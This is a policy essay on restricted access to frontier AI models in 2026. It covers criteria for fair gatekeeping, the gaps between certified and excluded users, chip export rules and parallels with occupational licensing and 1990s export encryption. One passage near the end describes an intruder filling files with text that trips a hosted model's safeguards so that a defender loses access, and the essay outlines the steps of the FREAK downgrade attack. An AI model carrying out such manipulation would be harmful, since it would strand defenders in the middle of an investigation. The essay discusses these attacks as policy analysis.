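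None of this pays for tests, but a fund could. If it covered whatever part of a $5 million licence exceeded 1% of a developer's revenue, a firm with $10 million in revenue would pay $100,000 and the fund would pay $4.9 million. Ten such firms would cost the public $49 million a year. The fund would need some way to check that an applicant had a model worth testing, or it would pay to test products with no prospect of sale.

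### Four conditions for a fair gate

Together, these arguments and complaints suggest that a fair gate would need published criteria, reasons for decisions, a right of appeal, expiry dates, and a way for those excluded to qualify. Those who never pass would still have guaranteed basic access.

#### Published criteria

Positions are hardly open to all if applicants can't find out what the positions require. Publishing the criteria could also help some criminals get in, but it could help many more honest applicants. Suppose 10,000 people apply for a security tier and 10 of them are malicious. Under vague criteria, the gatekeeper admits half of the honest applicants and one of the malicious ones. Under published criteria, applicants know what to send, so the gatekeeper admits 80% of the honest ones and three of the malicious ones. In this example, publishing the criteria lets in about 3,000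 more defenders and two more attackers.

Whether that is a good exchange depends on how much harm one attacker can do with the capability. It probably is for finding flaws in web applications. For help with a pathogen, the harm from two more attackers could outweigh the benefit to any number of honest users, so the gatekeeper should admit very few people, whatever the criteria.

Publishing the criteria also does less harm when they are hard to fake. Anyone can state a respectable purpose once they know the gatekeeper asks for one, but earning credit for reporting a serious vulnerability takes real work. Anthropic's Red Team list, which has been public since October, relies mostly on evidence that is hard to fake. Similarly, a regulator running a release gate can publish the dangers it tests for, the threshold and the consequences of crossing it, while keeping the test questions secret, as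 examination boards do. The coalition's concession about confidential portions allows this.

#### Reasons and appeal

Anderson argues that people must justify their conduct to one another, which implies that a refused applicant should be told why. Knowing the reasons also makes it possible to appeal. Anthropic could not answer the government's concern properly until it learned which weakness in Fable 5 had prompted the directive. Applicants whom Anthropic itself refuses may reapply after seven days, but the same company decides again, whereas an appeal would go to someone with no stake in the first decision.

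A slow appeal would be of little use. Leicht expects a restricted model to reach everyone in some form within a few months, so by the time a judgment came after a year, nobody would still be contesting access to it. The gatekeeper would need deadlines of days or weeks. The law could treat a missed deadline as approval for a low-risk capability, but could hardly do so for a dangerous one.

Some reasons for refusing a certificate will rest on secret intelligence. A judge could review that intelligence in private, perhaps with a security-cleared lawyer arguing for the applicant. This is weaker than an ordinary appeal because applicants cannot rebut evidence they have not seen, but it would at least prevent officials from inventing threats.

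#### Expiry dates

An expiry date on a certificate makes the licensed company justify itself again, as Jayapal's 10-year reapproval does. An expiry date on the restriction itself is the kind that helps people who are denied access, because the restriction ends unless lawmakers renew it. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would let its transparency and audit duties lapse after three years unless Congress renewed them.

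Three years may suit a statute, but it is too long for a restriction on a particular model, which rivals may match within months. A better rule would end such a restriction after, say, 90 days unless the gatekeeper renewed it with reasons. The Commerce Department's controls on Fable 5 lasted only 18 days, but no rule of this kind limited them. The danger may last longer than 90 days, so renewal must be quick enough to prevent a gap in the restriction.

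#### A route to qualify

Every excluded applicant should be able to do something that would qualify them for access. An individual researcher can't qualify for Red Team Access without founding a company, and a foreign agency had no way to qualify for Mythos 5.1. Project Glasswing's criterion was the importance of an organisation's software, which a small maintainer can't meet by working harder.

The gatekeeper might answer that some limits are not about merit. If its staff can monitor only 200 organisations, any others must be left out, however well qualified. That would justify a waiting list or a lottery among qualified applicants, but not a rule that refuses a whole class. For applicants excluded by nationality, the closest thing to a route to access would be an agreement under which their own government vets its agencies and researchers to an agreed standard and takes responsibility for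 them. The US government would have to trust that government, and would presumably refuse such an agreement with some countries.

### Capture and abuse

A public gatekeeper's mistakes and favouritism reach further than a private one's, because it decides access for the whole market rather than only for its own products.

Chip export licensing, a public gate, illustrates the danger. The Commerce Department runs it under the same secretary who signed the directive on Fable 5. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the administration agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, after months of lobbying by the company's chief executive. By May the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. Tencent got permission to buy 150,000 of these chips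 and Alibaba half as many. The Pentagon now classes both firms as Chinese military companies.

Commerce agents had also spent months investigating a large Nvidia customer, Megaspeed, for suspected smuggling. After Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, the case went to the Justice Department. The department says it followed proper procedure, and House Democrats are examining whether Nvidia holdings linked to the secretary's family influenced him.

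No one has shown that lobbying or money decided any of these licences, but the case still counts against assuming that moving a gate from a company to the state makes it impartial. It also gives some support to publishing approvals. The licensing figures became public because the chairman of a House committee released the records, about six months after the approvals they covered. If the department had published each approval immediately, Congress could have objected before any chips were due to ship.

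Jayapal's charter would be open to similar pressure. Every large developer would need a majority in Congress, and so would have good reason to cultivate its members. The November elections gave Democrats control of both houses from January, so a company that one Congress approved might face a hostile one at renewal. The 10-year term protects the company until then, but the power to revoke charters weakens that protection. A government able to close a company could also obtain the concessions on political content that the Center for American Progress fears, without asking for them in writing. Charter fees would fund the Authority, making it financially dependent on the industry it oversees.

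Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, has warned that companies may use safety concerns to lobby for rules that form a "moat" against competitors. A public charter is such a rule if incumbents shape it. Supporters can answer that a public gate comes with remedies that private ones lack. Protect Democracy, for example, can sue the administration to obtain its framework, but it has no comparable right to see how Anthropic chose the members of Glasswing. Separating the powers to write criteria, decide cases and hear appeals would also help, though it would slow decisions somewhat.

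### The gap that remains

Maria's dispute with her landlord shows why a guaranteed minimum cannot settle the positional complaint. In a simple model of a contest, each side's chance of winning is its share of their combined strength. If Maria's strength is 1 and her landlord's is 4, she has a one in five chance of winning.

| Situation | Maria's strength | Landlord's strength | Her chance of winning |
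|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 | 4 | 20% |
| She gets a token allowance | 3 | 4 | 43% |
| His lawyers also get a certified frontier model | 3 | 16 | 16% |
| They get it and she has no allowance | 1 | 16 | 6% |

These figures are also invented. Once the lawyers have the better model, she does nearly three times as well with the allowance as without it, but still worse than before anyone had AI. A fixed minimum will keep losing value in contests of this kind as the frontier advances. If the allowance covered the best generally available model each year, the gap would be limited to the difference between that model and the restricted ones.

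The allowance keeps its full value when its holder is not competing with others. A chain's better translator does not make Maria's translated menu any worse, although the chain may still undercut her prices.

Jayapal's proposal would limit the gap by restricting developers. Her outline would keep chartered companies out of search, social media, retail, banking and pharmaceuticals, so a developer could not use its own best model to take over those markets before anyone else could buy it. When asked, she said Amazon Web Services would have to divest either its cloud infrastructure or its AI systems (Saxena, 2026, *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems*). The rules would not bind customers, so a bank or law firm with a certificate could still use the restricted model against competitors who had none, unless the certificate limited it to work such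 as defending its own systems.

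## How large and how lasting the access gap has been

A law firm certified to use a restricted model has an advantage over its competitors only until they can use something as good. The restriction may delay them by only a few weeks, but it creates two classes of firm if they never catch up or if a newer restricted model always arrives before they do. The restrictions of 2026 include examples of both.

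### The delays of 2026

| Restriction | Length | Number admitted | Countries left out | General release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, from 7 April | Open-ended | About 50; about 200 from June | China; at first, most countries outside the US | No, but Fable 5 followed after 63 days, with safeguards |
| Fable 5, 12 June to 1 July | 19 days | None | All foreign nationals on paper; everyone in practice | Yes, worldwide |
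| Mythos 5, from 12 June | 14 days for the first US organisations, longer for others | More than 100 | All but the US in June | No |
| GPT-5.6, 26 June to 7 July | 11 days | 20 | All but the US | Yes |
| Mythos 5.1, from September | Open-ended | Not public | All but the US at release | No |
| Gemini 4 Argon, 30 September to 13 October | 13 days | Not public | Not public | Yes, for paying customers |
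| Mythos 5.2, from 9 November | Open-ended | Not public | No list; at least one Indian firm admitted | No, but Fable 5.2 came out the same day |
| GPT-6 Cyber, from November | Open-ended | Not public | Not public | No |

The dates are more reliable than the numbers. Harris and Cho's briefing for Congress, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, gives the same dates for the export controls as Anthropic does. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI launches most capable GPT model after delayed rollout* (2026) puts the public launch of GPT-5.6 late on a Tuesday, which was 7 July. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Limits Release Of New Model Under Pressure From US* attributes the figure of 20 partners for GPT-5.6 to Bloomberg, and OpenAI gave no number. The figure of "more than 100" for Mythos 5 comes from one unnamed person who spoke to Reuters, according to CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to some US companies*.

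Fable 5, GPT-5.6 and Argon were each held back as whole models for no more than three weeks. Google first released Argon to security organisations it had vetted through a programme called Fairwind. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* reports that these partners may not resell or share their access, so an organisation outside the programme could not benefit through a supplier's access. Two weeks later, anyone willing to pay could use the model, so this restriction hardly mattered.

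The open-ended restrictions mainly cover finding and exploiting software flaws, and Anthropic has kept them for each new Mythos model. In June and again in November, it sold the public the same underlying model that it gave to vetted organisations, but with safeguards that block much security work. Programmers and accountants therefore waited days or weeks for the newest general-purpose model in 2026. Security researchers without approval have waited eight months for the unblocked cyber capabilities that Anthropic first gave its partners in April, and they still have no release date.

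The countries left out changed from month to month. Anthropic's June expansion added organisations in India, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic brings its most powerful Mythos AI model to India*. ENISA learned of its admission at the end of May and had lost access by mid-June.

When the government let Mythos 5 return on 26 June, access depended more on whether a person's employer was approved than on the person's nationality. Mint's *Trump administration clears Anthropic to roll out Claude Mythos 5* reports that approved organisations could let their foreign staff use the model. Other organisations stayed under the export restrictions, according to Techzine's *U.S. determines who gets access to the most powerful AI models*. A French engineer at an approved American bank could therefore use Mythos 5, while one at an unapproved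 bank in Paris could not. OpenAI's preview had a similar effect. Its partners were all based in the United States, but their overseas employees also had access, as The New Indian Express' *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* reports.

By November at least one foreign company had gained access. Data Ingenious, an email-software firm in Jaipur, announced that it had access to Mythos 5.2, according to The Tech Portal's *India's Data Ingenious now has access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5.2* (2026). The first Glasswing list, seven and a half months earlier, had no Indian members, and India's software industry association had reportedly written to Anthropic to complain. One company's press release is weak evidence about access across India, especially since the company did not say which tier it had reached, but a ban on all foreign organisations would have excluded it.

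### How quickly the excluded catch up

People without a certificate can also close the gap by using another company's model or downloading one. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the frontier by about four months. In July Britain's AI Security Institute put the lag at four to seven months for cyber tasks. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks leading US companies are often only a few months apart, while Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind American ones.

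OpenAI caught up with Mythos Preview sooner than Anthropic expected, at least on one measure. On 2 June Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models of that class within six to 12 months. When OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 Sol later that month, 80 days after the announcement of Mythos Preview, it said that Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark. This is OpenAI's own claim about one test of the model's ability, and the public version released in July has safeguards that limit its use for attacks.

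RUSI questions the strength of the evidence that open models lag closed ones by a few months. It accepts that some open models are closing in on frontier systems on cyber benchmarks, but thinks closed models still reason better about the hardest exploits. It also stresses that results depend on the software around a model and the user's skill. According to Anthropic, a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercially available model and its own software to automate most of an operation against about 30 targets in late 2025. A skilled team can thus get more from an older model than a novice gets from the newest, and an unskilled person without access to frontier models is further behind than benchmarks would suggest.

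If the lag estimates are roughly right, a gate on hosted models puts excluded users only some months behind, because they can then download an equivalent. With a lag of four to seven months from 7 April, open models would have reached the level of Mythos Preview between early August and early November. A particular ability may arrive earlier or later than the average lag suggests. Once open models have it, a gate on the hosted version no longer keeps it from criminals, but honest applicants must still fill in forms to use that version.

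### The arithmetic of a hold

A delay in months can be turned into a difference in ability with the help of task horizons. A model's task horizon is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person would need, that it completes half the time. Several estimates made in 2026, including one by the AI Security Institute, have horizons doubling about every four months. If that pace holds, someone who is *d* months behind the frontier has a model whose horizon is shorter by a factor of

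G = 2<sup>d/4</sup>.

| Time behind | Example | Gap *G* |
|---|---|---|
| 11 days | GPT-5.6 preview | 1.06 |
| 19 days | Suspension of Fable 5 | 1.11 |
| 30 days | Government period in the June executive order | 1.19 |
| 63 days | From Mythos Preview to Fable 5 | 1.43 |
| 4 months | Open-weight models, Epoch AI's estimate | 2 |
| 7 months | Open-weight models on cyber tasks, upper estimate | 3.4 |
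| 12 months | Chinese models, Amodei's upper estimate | 8 |

Suppose certified users have a model with a horizon of 12 hours. Under a 30-day hold, excluded users have one with a horizon of about 10 hours, a difference few would notice. Under a four-month hold, their model has a horizon of six hours, so it cannot do some jobs that certified users can hand over in the morning and collect the next day.

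The formula assumes smooth progress, but companies release models in steps. Anthropic released four Mythos models in the 216 days from 7 April to 9 November, an average of 72 days apart. At the assumed pace, each should have been about 1.5 times as capable as the one before. Someone subject to a 30-day hold on every model would be behind by a factor of 1.5 for the first 30 days of each 72-day cycle and level for the other 42. The geometric mean of the gap over the cycle is still 1.19, but that person would be behind about 42% of the time.

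If the hold lasted longer than 72 days, this person would always be at least one model behind, even though every model reached him eventually. A series of temporary delays can therefore keep some users permanently behind others. Leicht predicted something close to this in the spring. He expected a new model to go first to the security agencies, then to trusted defenders, and then to firms that pass strict identity checks, with everyone else getting unlimited use only once its successor had entered the same pipeline. So far the whole-model holds have been much shorter than he feared.

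Whether such a ranking matters depends on what people do with the model. Under a constant four-month lag, the excluded person can do a task that needs a horizon of 16 hours four months after the certified person can. This only delays someone who wants to get that task done, but someone competing against a certified person stays behind, because by then the opponent's horizon is 32 hours. The ratio between their horizons stays at 2, while the difference grows from 8 hours to 16 and, a year after the first comparison, to 64.

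None of this describes the gap in cyber work, where Anthropic's test of Claude Opus 5.5 showed that the safeguards block tasks altogether. The newest restricted model, Mythos 5.2, is only a little better than Opus 5.5 at finding flaws. It found 10.2% more vulnerabilities in Anthropic's internal test on known flaws, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). The safeguards therefore matter far more to an unapproved security researcher than missing the latest model.

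### What a weaker model costs its user

Users' productivity rises more slowly than models' horizons. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Impacts* (2025), the economist Ali Merali gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers professional tasks to do with the help of one of 13 language models. Each year of progress in the models cut the time a task took by about 8%. At that rate, a 30-day hold denies the user a time saving of about 0.7%, or 16 minutes in a 40-hour week spent entirely on such tasks, and a four-month hold denies the user 2.7%, or about an hour.

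Merali's estimate comes from people who did the tasks themselves with a model's help, and they gained less in work where the model had to use tools. The estimate probably understates what is at stake when a newer model can complete a whole job that an older one leaves half finished. Mosk found that firms with access to Mythos Preview more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed.

In an earlier experiment by the same author, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), 300 professional translators completed 1,800 tasks with models trained on different amounts of computing power. Each tenfold increase in computing power made them 12.3% faster, and the gain in speed was four times as large for less skilled translators as for more skilled ones. If the pattern holds in other work, restricting access to general-purpose models would slow less skilled workers more than skilled ones. Requiring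 users to hold credentials would then tend to exclude the people with the most to gain, since they are less likely to have any.

In bargaining, even a small difference between models can move money from one side to the other. In *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic had Claude agents buy and sell personal belongings on behalf of 69 of its employees, each with a budget of $100. In one marketplace, the agents made 186 deals worth a little over $4,000. In other runs, the company gave some participants a stronger model and others a weaker one. Those with the stronger model did better, and those with the weaker one did not seem to notice the disadvantage.

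The sums were small and all the participants worked for one company, so the experiment cannot show what would happen with wages or rents. But the losers did not notice, which matters for gates because a refused applicant can complain, while someone who sells a car to a buyer with a better agent has no refusal to complain about and may think the price was fair. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found a similar imbalance when agents built on different models haggled over consumer products. Some models got significantly better results for their side, and some agents overspent their users' budgets or accepted unreasonable deals.

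Both experiments compared models that were on sale to the public. The disadvantage they measured can come from a cheaper subscription as easily as from restricted access, and most people who bargain through an agent in the next few years will probably face it because they have a cheaper subscription.

### Chips by country

Compute gates can produce a longer-lasting division than the holds on finished models. The clearest design was the US government's AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025, in its last week. It divided the world into three tiers:

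- The United States and 18 allies, among them Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, could buy advanced AI chips almost freely.
- Most other countries, including India, Israel, Poland and Switzerland, had a national limit of about 50,000 advanced chips for the years to 2027. Small orders did not count, and data-centre operators who met American security conditions could get allowances of their own.
- Countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia and Iran, could expect a refusal.

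The limit would have hurt a middle-tier country little at first and more every year. Running at a third of their top speed, 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the standard AI chip of the time, perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about ten weeks, which was enough to train one of the largest models of early 2025. If the largest training runs grow fourfold each year, the same chips need 40 weeks to train a frontier model a year later, and about three years the year after that. Newer chips would not have helped, because the limit applied to total processing power rather than the number of chips. Under a fixed quota, excluded countries therefore fall further behind each year, instead of staying a constant distance behind as they would under a delay.

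The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule and formally did so in November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) states that the rule "has never been enforced", so nobody can say what effect it would have had.

The November regulation that withdrew it is narrower and distinguishes between companies as well as countries. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because the department thinks buyers there are likely to divert them. Chips for companies headquartered in the United States are exempt, provided they report certain information. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Jakarta without a licence, while an Indonesian competitor has to apply for one.

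The regulation also requires a licence for a data centre abroad that gives companies from China or other embargoed countries remote use of a significant amount of computing power. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". An H100 is rated at about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 of them. Falcon was trained in 2023 on half as many chips, of an older type. Chinese companies can thus still rent enough to train a model that would have been respectable a few years ago, but not a frontier one.

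A country excluded by such a rule may decide to depend less on American models. RUSI lists national and regional efforts such as Latam-GPT in Latin America and SEA-LION in Southeast Asia, and notes that Singapore's national programme builds on Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models. These alternatives reduce what an excluded country loses. They also make the rule less useful to Washington, because customers move from American suppliers to Chinese ones.

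### Price and scarce computing power

Argon separates exclusion by a gate from exclusion by price, because the two applied at different times. Vetting kept free users of Google's Gemini app out for 13 days. Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users* reports that they still could not use the model after the wider release. Since then, only the price has excluded them.

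*Artificial Intelligence for the few*, a newsletter essay, tries to measure how many people cannot afford AI subscriptions by applying a United Nations standard for broadband. Under that standard, a service is affordable if it costs no more than 2% of a country's average income per head. OpenAI's $20-a-month subscription costs $240 a year, so it is affordable only where average income is at least $12,000. The $200-a-month subscription requires an average income of $120,000, which the author found in no country. In Uganda, Tanzania, Pakistan and Haiti, a year of the $200 subscription costs more than the average annual income. Within the United States, the author estimates that only the top 20% of earners can afford the expensive subscription and that the bottom 10% can afford neither.

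The essay's conclusion that only a handful of countries can afford even the $20 plan is too pessimistic. The World Bank counts more than 80 economies as high-income, and its threshold for that group is above $12,000, the average income at which the plan meets the 2% test. Users can also pay by the token. At Argon's introductory price of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a 1,000-token question with an answer of the same length costs 1.2 cents. A hundred of these a month cost $14.40 a year, which passes the 2% test wherever average income exceeds $720. At the later price, which is double, average income must exceed $1,440. However, paying by the token takes some technical skill and an accepted means of payment, and an agent that works all day uses far more tokens than a hundred such questions.

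The restricted models have become cheaper, but customers still have to be vetted. TecAdmin lists Mythos 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of what Mythos Preview cost in the spring. A scan that cost a small bank $100,000 in May would therefore cost $32,000 in November if it used the same number of tokens. Leicht had expected each new frontier model to cost more than the last. The lower price helps the small banks that Reuters described in May only if they also pass Anthropic's verification.

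Scarce computing power is harder to separate from the other two causes, because companies often ration it through prices and usage limits. When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, Anthropic let most subscribers use up to half of their weekly allowance on it for a week, then charged for it separately. No certificate was involved, and the government had already lifted its controls. The most likely explanation is that the company had too few chips to serve everyone at the old price, as one would expect from Leicht's argument about scarce chips.

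Comparing Fable 5.2 with Mythos 5.2 comes close to isolating the effect of restricting access. They have the same underlying model, price and limits, but differ in their safeguards and in who may use them. If two similar security firms used one model each, and the firm with Mythos 5.2 found more flaws, neither price nor a shortage of chips could explain the difference. Researchers would still have to find similar firms, because Anthropic chooses which firms to approve and those may differ from the rest.

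### What would show a permanent division

The evidence of 2026 covers eight months, which is too short to establish stratification. Three kinds of data would help to settle it.

One measure of the gap is the waiting time for each capability, counted from the first certified use to the first day an uncertified person could do the same thing by any route. For whole models, the waits from June to October were 19, 11 and 13 days, with no sign of lengthening. For cyber capabilities, the wait has not ended. If it exceeded the lag of open models generation after generation, something other than the certificate requirement would be keeping people out. If open models fell further behind, or governments restricted them too, the wait could become indefinite.

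Movement between the groups matters as much. A group of 200 organisations that admits hundreds more every quarter is very different from one whose members never change. Anthropic and OpenAI know how many people apply, how many they refuse, and how many of those they later admit. Publishing these figures by country and organisation size would show whether Data Ingenious was typical or a lucky exception.

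The most useful data would come from after the gap has closed. Suppose two security firms earn the same in April, when only one gets a restricted model, and by December that firm earns 10% more. The second firm then gets the model too. If the difference has vanished a year later, the restriction reduced the second firm's income only temporarily. If it is still 10%, perhaps because clients who switched have not come back, a temporary restriction has had a lasting effect. If it has grown to 20%, the first firm has used its head start to gain further advantages, and the restriction ended too late to make the two equal again.

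## What older licensing systems did to access

Access to some AI models has been restricted for eight months, which is too short a time to show whether a head start becomes permanent. Governments have restricted other things for decades, including who may practise a trade, how strong exported encryption could be, which drugs a company may sell and which states may hold nuclear weapons. Some of these systems protected insiders and disadvantaged newcomers. In others, newcomers kept entering, and some licences helped people whom employers had distrusted.

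### Pay and jobs in licensed occupations

In *Analyzing the Extent and Influence of Occupational Licensing on the Labor Market*, Kleiner and Krueger (2013) found from a specially designed national survey that 29% of US employees had a licence, and that licensed workers earned about 18% more. Government certification made much less difference to pay, as Friedman would have expected.

The licence itself may not account for the whole 18%, because people who obtain one may be more able or ambitious than people who don't. Kleiner and Soltas (2022), in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, reduced this problem by comparing states with different rules. Minnesota, for example, licenses dental assistants and Wisconsin does not. If these differences in rules are arbitrary, as the method assumes, differences in wages and employment between the states can be attributed to licensing.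 Moving an occupation from no licensing to full licensing raised wages by 15% and hours per worker by 3%, but cut employment by 29%.

In an occupation with 1,000 workers earning $20 an hour, those figures would leave 710 workers earning $23. The other 290 would do something else, and customers would get about 27% fewer hours of work at a higher price.

Customers may still gain if the work gets better. Kleiner and Soltas estimate that customers valued licensed work more, which offset 80% of the higher price. Higher wages covered only about 60% of the cost to workers of the required training. Overall, the combined benefit to workers and customers from the service fell by 12%, and workers bore 70% of that loss. Where a state exempts people already in the job, newcomers bear the workers' share.

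These results apply to occupations that some states license and others do not. For occupations that every state licenses, such as medicine, Kleiner and Soltas extrapolate that a licence raises what customers are willing to pay by 50%, which would make licensing worthwhile. For occupations that no state licenses, they extrapolate no increase.

These figures do not estimate the net cost of restricting access to AI, because Kleiner and Soltas assume that nobody outside the transaction is harmed, and harm to outsiders is the main reason for restricting frontier models. Their evidence is more useful for showing who bears the cost. A security-testing firm with Red Team Access can charge more if fewer rivals have it, so its customers pay more and the refused rivals lose business. But an apprentice electrician needs years of training, while an applicant to Anthropic needs documents and perhaps a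 few weeks' wait, so the paperwork alone should deter fewer people than an apprenticeship does. Most of the exclusion comes from rules that refuse whole groups.

Blair and Chung (2018), in *How Much of Barrier to Entry is Occupational Licensing?*, reached a similar result by another method, comparing counties on either side of a state border, where workers face much the same local economy but different licensing laws. They found that licensing reduced the supply of workers by 17% to 27%. They also cite evidence that licences valid in only one state reduced workers' moves between states by 36%, while national licences did not reduce them.

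AI certificates currently resemble the state licences. OpenAI does not recognise Anthropic's approval, so a consultant who wants both companies' restricted models must be vetted twice. With a shared certificate he would be vetted only once, but a mistaken refusal would shut him out of both.

Recognising outside credentials can also admit weaker applicants. Some states let experienced lawyers from elsewhere practise without sitting the bar exam again. *Occupational Licensing and Labor Market Mobility* (2024) reports that these waivers raised the number of experienced lawyers obtaining a new licence by 38%, but that the additional lawyers faced more professional discipline. An AI company can withdraw access after misuse, much as a state can discipline a bad lawyer, but by then an attack may already have happened.

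### Certificates that replaced suspicion

Blair and Chung found that licensing reduced the supply of Black workers less than that of white workers. In later work, they offer a reason a licence might be worth more to people whom employers distrust. Many licensing laws bar people with serious criminal records. An employer who can't check records may suspect Black men in general of having one, but a licence issued under such a law shows that the applicant is not barred.

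Suppose an employer would pay $20 an hour to a worker without a criminal record and $12 to one with a record, but cannot tell them apart. He believes that 10% of one group of applicants have records and 30% of another, so he offers the first group $19.20 and the second $17.60. Once the job requires a licence that people with records cannot get, he offers every licence holder $20. The licence raises the wage offer by 80 cents an hour for holders in the first group and $2.40 for those in the second, which closes the wage gap between them.

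The figures are invented, but the pattern matches the findings of *Job Market Signaling Through Occupational Licensing* (Blair and Chung, 2025). The licence raised Black men's wages most in occupations that exclude felons, particularly at small businesses and in states that stop employers from asking about criminal records on application forms. The exclusion counters prejudice, but it also shuts people with records out of these jobs altogether.

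A licensing requirement must also give employers information about the workers who meet it. In Blair and Chung (2020), *A Model of Occupational Licensing and Statistical Discrimination*, a licence screens out nobody if it costs nothing to obtain and everybody if it is infinitely costly. Between these extremes, an expensive requirement can still be a poor one. American accountants once needed 120 hours of university credits to qualify, but states gradually raised this to 150, in effect adding a fifth year of study. Sutherland, Uckert and Vetter (2024), in *Occupational Licensing and Minority Participation in Professional Labor Markets*, found that the decline in entry was 13% greater among minority candidates than among others. In a brief on the same research, Sutherland and colleagues conclude that the quality of accountants at best stayed the same.

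Companies and governments deciding who may use a restricted model now rely on nationality the way employers relied on suspicion. A certificate could replace nationality as the test if foreigners could earn one. An Indian researcher with credited reports of serious flaws could then show that she is trustworthy without waiting for her whole country to be trusted. A certificate closed to foreigners can't do this, because it has the same suspicion built in. The rule that keeps individuals out of Red Team Access has the same defect as the accountants' fifth year, because setting up a firm costs money but is weak evidence of a tester's skill or honesty.

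Nursing shows that a licence need not reduce entry much. *The Labor-Market Effects of Occupational Licensing Laws in Nursing* found that licensing raised nurses' wages by 5% to 10%, with no evidence that it reduced the number of nurses. It also found that wages rose faster for minority nurses than for others. The estimated effect on minority participation was negative, but too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

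### How the insiders' advantage grows

When a state starts to license an occupation, it usually exempts existing practitioners from the new requirements, a practice called grandfathering. Han and Kleiner studied 75 years of data on 15 occupations that every state licenses. Grandfathered workers' wages rose by almost 5%, while states kept raising the requirements for newcomers.

The pay gains from licensing have also gone increasingly to people who were already well paid. *Analyzing the Effects of Occupational Licensing on Earnings Inequality* (Bae, Kleiner and colleagues, 2025) compared workers in 22 licensed occupations with similar workers elsewhere from 1983 to 2019. The pay gap grew slightly overall and significantly in high-paying occupations, but not in lower-paying ones. Demand for skilled work, especially in health care, rose over the same years, so licensing alone did not cause the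 change. But licensing prevents new workers from entering quickly to meet rising demand, which lets people who already have a licence charge more.

Both practices have appeared in AI within a year. Anthropic moved Project Glasswing's members into its highest tier while outsiders had to apply. OpenAI relaxes the safeguards on its newest models only for users with the stricter Daybreak Red. Each model is out of date within months, so a member's gain from any one of them is limited. Membership could be worth much more if it also brings early access to each successor.

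### Weak encryption for foreigners

When the US government restricted exports of encryption in the 1990s, it still allowed companies to sell a weakened version abroad. Woodfield (2015) explains that the rules limited RSA keys for website connections to 512 bits. A key of that size is a number of about 155 digits, made by multiplying two primes, and anyone who can find the primes can read the messages it protects. Officials thought this was strong enough for everyday use, but the government could break it.

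American companies could sell strong encryption at home, but their servers also had to communicate with foreign browsers. They therefore built both strong encryption and a set of weak methods, called export cipher suites, into their software. The government later relaxed the export rules, and by 2000 browsers could use stronger encryption, but much of the software kept the weak methods.

In March 2015 researchers showed how to exploit them in an attack called FREAK:

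1. A browser opens a connection by listing the encryption methods it supports. An attacker who controls part of the network, such as a public wireless router, alters this message to ask for export-grade encryption.
2. A server that still supports the old methods answers with a 512-bit key.
3. The browser should refuse the key, since it never asked for one so weak. As the CERT Coordination Center's *SSL/TLS implementations accept export-grade RSA keys (FREAK attack)* (2015) explains, some software accepted it anyway.
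4. The attacker finds the two primes, which by 2015 cost as little as $100 in rented computing power, and can then read the traffic. He can also forge the final check that would have revealed his change to the first message.

Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015) reported that more than a third of the websites with trusted certificates were vulnerable to the attack. LWN noted that the National Security Agency's website was one of them.

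Two months later another group of researchers published Logjam, an attack that forces a connection down to export-grade Diffie-Hellman. Diffie-Hellman is a method by which two computers agree on a secret key, and its security depends on a large prime number, which many servers can share. After a week of calculations for one 512-bit prime, the researchers needed only about a minute to break any connection that used it. Of the vulnerable servers, 82% used the same prime. Browser makers responded by rejecting short primes.

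A rule meant to keep foreigners' communications readable thus left Americans exposed about 15 years after it had lapsed. The damage lasted because the two versions had to work together, and because the weak one was on millions of machines that no one could update at once. Neither is true of hosted AI models, since Fable 5 does not need to communicate with Mythos 5 and Anthropic can retire either in a day. But if a government allowed companies to publish only weakened open-weight models, the copies would outlast the rule, though people could stop using them when better ones appeared.

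A more worrying parallel with FREAK is that an attacker could force a victim into the weak mode, using the restriction against the people it was supposed to protect. Safeguards stopped Hugging Face's staff from using hosted models to analyse July's attack. An intruder who knew this could fill his files with text that sets off the safeguards. A defender without a certificate would then lose access to the model, or have to use an older one, in the middle of an investigation.

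### Drug approval

Carpenter and Ezell point out that the main cost of getting a new drug approved by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is the experiments that come before the decision, not the decision itself. Large patient trials can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, far more than most small companies have.

Small companies have nevertheless remained important in discovering drugs. The company that applies for approval, known as the sponsor, need not be the one that discovered the molecule. A small firm can take a drug through the early trials and then sell it, or the right to market it, to a larger firm that pays for the remaining trials. US law also waives the application fee of several million dollars for a small company's first drug. Approval costs have therefore pushed small firms into partnerships more than out of the industry, and the large partner usually takes much of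 the profit.

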